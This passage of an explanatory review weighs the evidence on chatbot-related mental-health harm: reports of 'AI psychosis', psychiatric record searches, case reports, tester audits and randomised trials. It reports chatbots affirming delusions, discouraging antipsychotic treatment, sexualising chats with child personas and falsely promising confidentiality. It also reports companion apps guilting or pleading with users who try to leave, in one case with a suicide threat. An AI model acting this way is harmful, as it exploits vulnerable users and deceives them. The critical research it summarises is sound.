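| Loss of insight | 21 (22.1%) | 54 (60.0%) |
| Isolation | 29 (30.5%) | 76 (84.4%) |
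| Relationship breakdown | 18 (18.9%) | 43 (47.8%) |
| Admission to hospital | 19 (20.0%) | 20 (22.2%) |

Some of these gaps reflect what each person could see. A wife notices that her husband has stopped coming to dinner, but she may never read what the chatbot wrote to him. He knows what it wrote and whether he tried to stop using it and couldn't. This could explain why first-hand reports mention compulsive use and chatbots encouraging harm so much more often than second-hand ones.

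Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who don't recognise that their delusions could be false may be less likely to report them, so relatives would report more of these cases. They also suggest that relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases. The hospital figures only weakly support the second explanation, since the two groups had nearly the same admission rate.

The form probably accounts for part of the difference. It included a direct question for relatives about whether the person had withdrawn from other people, and 84.4% of their reports described isolation. It had no question for them about sleep or whether the chatbot had encouraged harm, so relatives had to think of mentioning these themselves. Another question was how the person's behaviour or emotions had changed "after connecting with the AI", which presupposes that they had changed and that the change came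 after the person started using the chatbot.

The median age was also lower in first-hand reports (30) than in second-hand ones (38), and 12 of the 13 under-18s were reporting on themselves. The percentages therefore can't show what a relative and a user would each have said about the same case.

Morrin and colleagues put the overall rate of earlier illness at 32.4%, which may be the most misleading figure in the study because the relatives' form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among the people who described their own experience, 54.7% reported a psychiatric diagnosis. A reader who took the lower figure at face value would think that two in three people in the study had been well before they used a chatbot.

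The reports were hard to interpret, even for the clinicians. Before a third rater was brought in, they agreed in 70.8% of cases on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52). Kappa was only 0.44 for whether the chatbot had encouraged harm, so the count of 20 first-hand reports of this is rough. Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide. Only three of all 185 reports described a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs, but people writing to a support group about harm have little reason to mention a chatbot's helpful responses.

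Most of the 86 dated cases began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April, but also that more people were using chatbots. The form opened that August, so some of the cluster might be due to people remembering recent events better.

### Searches of psychiatric records

Psychiatric notes avoid some of these problems because staff write them to treat patients, not to report harm from chatbots. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

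Staff wrote more than 10 million notes about 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched these for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently judged whether each note suggested possible harm. Of the 38 patients whose notes did, 11 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Other problems were less common.

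The 38 make up 0.07% of the patients, but this figure doesn't measure the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Character.AI. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the professor who led the research, thinks many more cases went undetected. He also says such notes probably became more common over time partly because staff grew more aware of the technology.

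The researchers also found 32 patients whose notes described uses that might help with mental health, including learning about an illness, a form of talk therapy, and companionship to ease loneliness. Another 20 patients used chatbots for practical tasks. The notes don't establish that chatbots made any of these patients better or made the 38 worse.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) later did a similar study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searching notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. They identified 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013% of the 215,712 who received mental health care. Only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder could be among the 28, so the rate among such patients must be higher.

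Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients. They thought it had brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, a larger share than among psychotic patients who used AI harmlessly or only had delusions about it. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of the illness may be especially vulnerable. The difference may also arise because doctors ask more questions about a patient's life during a first episode and so record more chatbot use.

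Most of the 28 patients with a first episode of psychosis had a history of psychiatric illness. Before the episode, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

### What clinicians see that reporters may miss

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. A newspaper might have reported only her grief and the chatbot's flattery, but her doctors also knew her medical history. She had depression and anxiety, took a prescribed stimulant, had just gone 36 hours without sleep, and described herself as prone to magical thinking.

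They had her chat logs too. ChatGPT first warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. After she pressed on through another sleepless night, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and said, "You're not crazy." She entered a psychiatric hospital several hours later, and her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication.

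Three months later she fell ill again. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, gone back on the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She was still talking to ChatGPT at length, but a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate", had replaced GPT-4o. Her delusions returned largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped her delusions form the first time, but accept that the relapse could mean its role was more coincidental than causal. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was probably not the only cause.

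Drugs were the more likely cause of the psychosis in a London case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking several drugs, including magic mushrooms, at an event. He slept about five hours over six nights. ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It also gave him sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan.

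The doctors thought the drugs had probably caused the episode and that the chatbot's contribution was speculative. But ChatGPT discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited advice from a chatbot when he refused it. A chatbot can do harm by interfering with treatment, even if it did not help cause the illness. He later improved in hospital, where staff barred him from ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping, taking medication and no longer using drugs.

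*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case, in which a 19-year-old had already been diagnosed with psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI. A parent who noticed only those evenings might easily have thought they came before the illness.

Clinicians can also look for physical causes. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with grandiose delusions, but also with fever, confusion and total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of messages in which a chatbot wrongly told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and suggested that she had supernatural powers. An infection or other illness affecting the brain can cause similar symptoms, so doctors investigated her physical health extensively, which the chat log alone would have given them no reason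 to do.

But clinicians know about the chats only if somebody tells them. Sewell Setzer's therapist never learned that he used Character.AI. Chatbot use is now so common that finding it in a psychotic patient's history is weak evidence that it caused the psychosis. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of more than 1,200 American psychologists surveyed said their patients were using AI.

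### How one story leads to the next

Journalists and doctors who write case reports look for unusual cases. A man who chats for 300 hours and warns security agencies about his discovery is more likely to appear in print than one who gradually stops calling his friends. Published cases may therefore make the harm look more sudden and bizarre than it usually is. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that current understanding of "AI psychosis" comes largely from media stories and single case reports.

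Hindsight especially affects relatives' accounts. A mother whose son has died may remember every evening he spent in his room and forget that he did the same the year before. Dated records, such as the location data from the AirTag in Wongbandue's jacket, help because people can't reinterpret them the way they reinterpret memories.

Coverage can also change what people report. Brooks posted about his experience on Reddit, which led the Times to contact him. According to Michigan Public (2026), a man named James still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he read the Times article and realised that the same thing had happened to him. The article helped James recognise his delusion, but other readers may use the same explanation, in similar words, for a breakdown that had a different cause.

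Some people also appear in more than one source. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), which summarises what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the Times, describes a health worker on ADHD medication who thought her dead brother was communicating through a chatbot. She is almost certainly Ms. A. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) also lists her in a table, along with Jacob Irwin, who is suing OpenAI. A Vanderbilt psychologist told the Times about seven patients, some of whom may be among the 28 in the hospital's own study. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, one of the numbered "cases" is an expert commentary and another is a review of other research. Adding up the totals would therefore count some patients more than once and include cases that aren't patients.

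The Danish notes are the least likely to have been influenced much by press coverage. The search of those notes ended on 12 June 2025, about eight weeks before the Times published Brooks's story, so the story could not have influenced the staff who wrote them. Most of the personal accounts in the 185-report study came later, as did some of the Vanderbilt records.

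## Tests by researchers posing as users

Testers can create new chats, while reporters and doctors who investigate a user's breakdown have to work with whatever chats survive. The tester opens an account, plays a set role, such as a 13-year-old with depression, and saves every reply. Someone then scores the replies against a list of questions, such as whether the chatbot suggested a helpline.

These tests are direct evidence of what a product will write, and they don't depend on a relative's memory or a lawyer's choice of excerpts. They are weaker evidence of what real users see, because the tester decides what to say and how hard to push. They also can't show harm, because the "depressed 13-year-old" is an adult playing a role.

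### Fifty hours as children on Character.AI

In 2025, adults working for two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, talked to 50 Character.AI characters using accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours, according to ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). They classified 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech.

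The testers invented five children aged 12 to 15, gave each one interests and worries, and assigned each ten characters to talk to. They stated the child's age within the first five minutes, so it appeared in the conversation as well as the account. A character based on Rey from *Star Wars* told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants. Another, based on the American footballer Patrick Mahomes, insisted to a 15-year-old that it was the real Mahomes.

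The groups reported one harmful interaction every five minutes, but this isn't the rate an ordinary child would encounter. After a 15-minute chat with each character, the testers dropped the 24 that only gave perfunctory answers or repeated what the user wrote. These first chats took about 12.5 hours, roughly a quarter of the testing time, and the testers spent the rest with the 26 liveliest characters. They also sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves.

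The 669 replies the groups counted as harmful would be about 22% of the total if the characters replied once a minute, and about 7% if they replied three times a minute. The groups published the full transcripts, so a sceptic could count the replies and rescore them. An independent check would be useful because the groups campaign on child safety and define harm broadly. They count a character's claim to have felt abandoned while the child was away as one instance of harm, the same as a simulated sexual act.

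The researchers' leading questions do little to excuse the worst of these replies. Two of the invented children were curious about romance, as many real 12- and 14-year-olds are. No adult character should respond sexually to a child who has given her age, regardless of who raised the subject.

Character.AI told The Washington Post that users had created the characters based on Timothée Chalamet and Chappell Roan, and that it had removed them. But the company's model wrote the characters' replies, and these were among about 18 million characters on the site. The ban on open-ended chats for under-18s came two months after the groups published their findings, so children can no longer officially use the product the groups tested.

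### Five therapists and one patient

In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested what Character.AI would write to an adult. They work for the consumer groups US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One researcher played a patient with anxiety and depression who disliked their antidepressant and the psychiatrist who prescribed it. The researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters (four therapists and a psychiatrist).

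Two of the five were cautious at first but eventually supported the patient's wish to come off the drug and gave them a plan. The psychiatrist character was still telling the patient not to do it alone at message 92, but by message 149 it was praising the patient's courage and offering to work out a timeline. One of the therapists later wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

Hengesbach and Winters conclude that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, and OpenAI has acknowledged this about ChatGPT. But the therapist's replies didn't weaken steadily. It urged caution at message 48, praised the patient's "bravery" about 15 messages later, warned about the risks of stopping suddenly at message 68, and gave its plan at message 97. The patient also grew more determined, so the test can't separate the effect of a long conversation from that of a persistent user. A better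 test would send the same request early in some conversations and late in others.

Results also depend on chance, because a language model's output is partly random and the same message can get a different answer each time. If a character gives dangerous advice in 30% of conversations, a tester who tries it once will miss the problem 70% of the time. Two failures in five conversations are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, even if the five characters were a random sample. The test shows that a patient could get this advice from a character with millions of recorded interactions, but it gives almost no indication of how many patients do.

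The finding on privacy is firmer because all five characters promised confidentiality when asked whether they would share what the patient told them. Character.AI's terms let the company use and commercialise what people write. The characters were still making this promise seven months after the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked, in June 2025, for an investigation into therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that made false claims about licences and confidentiality. Jones reports that state attorneys general have since quoted one of the promises in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

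Character.AI warns users on screen to treat everything as fiction, and therapist characters open with a notice that they are not real or licensed. That notice disappears once the conversation starts, and one character was labeled a licensed therapist in its own description.

### Companion apps and general assistants in a crisis

Unlike these two tests, which covered only Character.AI, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared how 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants responded to the same three cases, in which a teenager disclosed suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or substance use. One investigator held all 75 conversations using standard prompts, and two paediatricians scored them without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

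| What the paediatricians looked for | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 10 (22.2%) | 25 (83.3%) |
| Empathetic | 19 (42.2%) | 28 (93.3%) |
| Easy to understand | 32 (71.1%) | 29 (96.7%) |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more care | 18 (40.0%) | 27 (90.0%) |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 5 (11.1%) | 22 (73.3%) |

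For the first three measures, the table counts only conversations with the top score. The companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, which is much of what their makers sell. In the sexual assault case, one chatbot wrote, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention," according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

The scorers did not see the chatbots' names, which makes this better evidence than the advocacy groups' counts. However, the statistics treat the 75 conversations as independent, even though each chatbot supplied three. Most of the gaps are so large that they would probably remain under a stricter calculation, but the companion chatbots may have done badly because small companies spend less on safety. The typical companion site had 1.8 million visits a month, compared with 152 million for the typical assistant.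 Comparing only the largest companion apps with the assistants would help show whether company size explains the gaps.

Brewster told Science News that it was hard to judge quality in general because the researchers had not tested clinicians on the same cases. A tired doctor on a night shift might also score below 100%.

### Explicit statements and scattered clues

Common Sense Media has tested both kinds of product with a mental health lab at Stanford. Its testers use accounts modelled on teenagers and try subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content (Torney, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). In April 2025 it assessed Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them (Common Sense Media, *AI Companions Decoded*, 2025). The testers found that harmful sexual role-play was "easily elicited", according to Fortune's (2025) summary.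 The word "elicited" suggests that the testers were trying to produce it, which is a reasonable way to find faults but doesn't reliably measure how common they are.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unacceptable for teenagers' mental health support in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. Its testers had sent thousands of queries, and the assistants did better when a short exchange mentioned suicide or self-harm outright, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. They were much less reliable at noticing signs of conditions such as psychosis or disordered eating. Common Sense Media acknowledged recent improvements in how the assistants handled explicit statements, but an "unacceptable" rating reflects a judgment about how much risk a child should face, and a product can improve a good deal and still receive it.

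In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research for Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers answer messages from people in distress, and found a similar pattern. Newer models respond better to direct statements such as "I want to end it", and the latest ones score almost perfectly on existing benchmarks. Models do worse when the clues are indirect or spread over several messages, which is how many teenagers talk. In one study, a fictional girl wrote that she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. This appears to be the test in which Clark (2025) posed as distressed teenagers.

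Most of the studies in the review used one prompt and one reply, so they could not detect failures that develop over a long conversation. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, consulted clinicians to write 30 questions about suicide at different levels of risk. Ryan McBain, the study's lead author, said that conversations that start innocuously "can evolve in various directions", according to the Augusta Free Press. When the Associated Press asked for comment, Anthropic said it would review the study, OpenAI said it was developing better ways to detect distress, and Google did not respond.

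Testers can also push too hard. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm, and got harmful content 44% of the time. When the chatbot refused, the testers said they needed the answer for a presentation or a friend. A real 13-year-old could easily think of that excuse, but the 44% doesn't measure what happens to one who accepts the refusal. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* reports more cautious responses. When an invented teenager kept asking two chatbots how to lose weight quickly, they sympathised and explained why it was a bad idea, but did not ask about the teenager's situation.

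Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed real young people to see what happened after a chatbot's reply. In most tests, a reply earns credit for including a helpline number, but in one set of interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none had called a helpline the chatbot recommended. A company could therefore raise its chatbot's score by adding the number to more replies without making anyone safer.

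The tests also go out of date quickly. Companies have replaced many of the models that testers tried in 2025, and Character.AI may have changed too, since Oberoi tried and failed in October 2026 to reproduce the replies in Kentucky's complaint. Old results can still be evidence of what a teenager might have read at the time, which is what matters in a lawsuit, but a parent choosing an app today needs newer results.

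### What companion apps write when a user says goodbye

In one set of tests, the researchers also ran experiments to see whether the chatbots' replies changed what people did. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They chose the goodbye because it clearly marks when someone wants to stop, as De Freitas explained to Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*.

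De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among the longest conversations. They interpret the higher share as a sign that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, but they searched whole conversations for farewell words, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain one.

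They then tested six apps, with 200 goodbyes each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a prepared line such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the app's reply. They call these 1,200 "real farewells", which is misleading because only the apps' messages were real. Two of the researchers sorted the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

They judged 59.0% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57.0% of Talkie's, 31.0% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The total across the five apps was 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37.4%. Tangermann's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* gives 43%, which doesn't match these counts. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

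The audit can't show that any company intended this. On apps where people choose among thousands of characters, a character may beg the user to stay because somebody wrote it to be possessive. Replika's 31.0% is harder to explain this way, because Replika gives each user a single companion and promotes it as caring.

### Does it keep people talking?

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to choose and send a goodbye message. Jessie replied with one of six lines, assigned at random. The control group got a friendly goodbye, and the others got lines taken from the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

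The table shows the results alongside those of the audit. The counts in the second column were calculated from the percentages that De Freitas and colleagues report. A few replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Found in the audit, per 1,000 goodbyes to the five apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | – | 0.23 | 16 |
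| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 58 | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 50 | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 74 | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 128 | 0.98 | 43 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 12 | Not tested | Not tested |

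Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues write that the tactics raised engagement by "up to 14×". That figure comes from the fear-of-missing-out group, where people sent an average of 3.60 messages, an increase of more than 14 times over the 0.23 sent after a friendly goodbye. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone answers a friendly goodbye. The absolute difference was about three messages and 82 seconds.

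The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person stayed and sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were going. Some were polite even after Jessie had grabbed their arm, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the fear-of-missing-out line worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. People who received it were more curious than the control group but enjoyed themselves no more, which suggests that they hadn't stayed just for enjoyment. The evidence that curiosity made people stay is weaker than the evidence that the line did, because the researchers assigned the lines at random but only asked about people's feelings afterwards.

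In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and judged the company behind it. The needy and restraining lines made them more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The fear-of-missing-out line had neither effect, so a company could use the most effective tactic with little harm to its reputation. De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at detecting this tactic, but his own participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed it without minding much. Noticing may still offer some protection, since a later summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), reports that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

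This is unusually strong evidence about one way an app can cause overuse. The audit shows that popular apps write such lines. The experiments show that the lines themselves keep people in the conversation, because people were randomly assigned to receive them and the researchers measured what people did instead of asking them to recall it. The logs of harmed users couldn't show whether romantic messages themselves kept people talking.

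The effect is small, however. If each tactic worked as it did in the experiment, together they would add about 15 seconds to an average goodbye on the five apps, because most replies contain no manipulation and the strongest tactic is among the rarer ones. People paid to chat with an unfamiliar companion called Jessie also have less reason to stay than someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year. A long-term user might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

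### Longer relationships and the messages that follow

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so the interviews can't show how common this behavior is. But they show that users encounter the tactic outside a test, and in a harsher form than any line Jessie used.

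Companion apps can also draw users in through features outside the conversation. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription. Two people independently annotated what they saw after sign-up. The researchers found that all five apps had designs that served the company at the user's expense. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters. Linky has slot-machine games and daily tasks, and sends messages from strangers who may be human or AI.

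Character.AI emailed Hengesbach and Winters's tester to say "Therapy bot sent you a message", with the start of the message visible in the inbox preview. The email contained only a button that led back to the chat. An email like this can start a new conversation when the user had meant to stay away, rather than just extending one by a minute or two, as a chatbot can by resisting a goodbye. Character.AI could measure the effect by withholding the emails from a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users came back.

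## Experiments and sudden product changes

The farewell experiments measured the effect of one line of text over the next few minutes. Other researchers have run trials lasting from 15 minutes to a month, measuring loneliness, attachment to the chatbot and time spent with other people. They generally found that a chat briefly relieves loneliness, several weeks of chatting change it very little, and a warmer chatbot leaves people more attached.

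### What random assignment fixes

Suppose 200 people join a trial and 60 of them are depressed. If participants chose whether to use a companion app, perhaps 45 of the 60 would choose it, and the app's users would look worse off even if the app had no effect. If researchers instead assign people by coin flip, about 30 of the depressed people end up in each group. Random assignment also tends to balance traits the researchers didn't measure, such as shyness or a recent divorce. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the cause should be something the researchers assigned.

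Random assignment balances only the groups it creates. If researchers assign people to a voice or a text chatbot but let them talk for as long as they like, comparing those who talked longer with those who talked less is no better than a survey. Dropouts can also unbalance the assigned groups, for example if the loneliest members of one group quit.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Personal topics included what the participant was most grateful for, and non-personal topics included how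 historical events shaped modern technology. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial, or about 109 in each of the nine groups.

The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life). The first three rows of the table compare randomly assigned groups, but the last row does not, because participants chose how long to talk.

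| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal conversation, against open-ended | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More daily use, per standard deviation (not randomised) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These figures appear to be questionnaire points, so the largest effect of random assignment is about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. It also contradicts the common expectation that a more human voice makes people more dependent.

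Fang and colleagues adjusted the randomised comparisons for time spent, which makes them harder to interpret. People assigned a voice chatbot talked for longer, so the time was partly a result of the assignment. Someone deciding which version to offer would want to know its total effect, but the adjusted figures leave out any effect of the extra time.

Because people were randomly assigned to a design, the study can also test how design affects time spent. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The researchers estimated the text times using rules of thumb, so the comparison between the two voices, a gap of about 11%, is more reliable.

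*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of the same trial, divides participants into tenths by how long they talked. It reports that the heaviest users socialised less by the end and became more dependent. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. The trial randomised the voice but not how long people talked, so it doesn't establish that an engaging voice makes people more dependent by getting them to talk more.

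Fang and colleagues write in a heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness, but in the abstract they say only that the two are correlated. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the study. If a woman's relationship ended in the second week, for example, the break-up might make her both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

The trial also lost three in five of the people who enrolled. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the task for three days running, sent too few messages, returned surveys late or used the wrong version of the chatbot. If more people left one group because its chatbot bored or upset them, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so the baseline included any dependence that formed in the first few days. Because every participant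 had a chatbot, the trial can only compare chatbot designs.

### Relief after a quarter of an hour

The evidence for brief relief is stronger. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points in the companion group and 7.1 in the group that talked to a person. It did not change significantly in the YouTube group and rose by 4.9 points in the group that did nothing. Only 54 people talked to the companion and 46 to a person. If no human partner turned up within a minute, the software moved the participant to a chatbot presented as a person, so assignment to those two groups wasn't fully random.

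A later experiment with 1,381 people is more convincing because everyone talked to a chatbot for the same length of time, 15 minutes. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 with an unemotional assistant, and did not fall with a chatbot that could do little beyond arithmetic and grammar. All three chatbots ran on the same model, so the difference came from their instructions. People who talked to the companion felt much more "heard", which may be why it helped. But participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, since the questions before and after the chat were about loneliness.

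De Freitas and colleagues also ran a seven-day trial. The 314 people who talked to the companion every day and finished the week were on average 5.9 points less lonely after each session than before it. The 362 people in the control group only answered a short questionnaire each day, yet their loneliness fell at least as fast over the week. The companion seems to have helped each evening, but the relief showed no sign of building up from day to day.

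### Three weeks of Replika, two weeks of texting

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. But with only about 78 people per group at the end, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which would include most effects in this field.

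The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chats may have encouraged people to seek out others, or left them wanting something Replika couldn't give. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But the researchers did not assign anyone to see it that way, and these participants' social health scores did not show a matching change.

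Four weeks after the trial, 40 of 65 people were still playing the word games or had continued for a while, compared with 14 of 65 for Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this complicates the idea that companions are inherently addictive. The result does count against the strongest version of that idea, but researchers assigned Replika to these people, and someone who downloads it after a divorce may find it much harder to stop using it.

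Texting a fellow student eased loneliness more than talking to a chatbot in a trial of 296 first-semester university students. For *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had students text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Those who texted a person became about 9% less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). New students may especially value texting each other because they could become real friends on campus. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat relief after one chat as a cure for loneliness.

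### Turning the warmth up and down

The most informative trial on attachment comes from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, wanted to vary how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship, much as a drug trial varies the dose. They found a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that made its replies warmer and more personal. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

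new activations = original activations + λ × relationship-seeking direction

At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, professed feelings and talked about itself, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Users could not easily change either manner through conversation, although they often can when a chatbot's personality comes only from written instructions.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ and asked them to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

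In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Over the month, the warmer versions left people about six points sadder when the week's conversations ended and about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction.

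Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about 0.28, so companies may already be fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment. Making the model warmer also made it much more sycophantic in separate tests, so some of the attachment may come from flattery.

The figure most likely to mislead is the 23.0% of participants who showed "signals of dependency formation", meaning that their sadness at parting tended to rise over the month while their liking fell. The researchers sorted people into four groups by the direction of these two trends, so about a quarter would have fallen into this group if everyone's answers had varied at random.

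The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version to political conversations with a cold one, the estimate was one more for every 11 people. They call these numbers "needed to harm", but the pattern is not a diagnosis, and nobody has shown that these people went on to suffer.

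People who discussed their feelings with the chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who talked to the chatbot only once, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, which suggests a missed benefit more than harm. This is only tentative evidence, because the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

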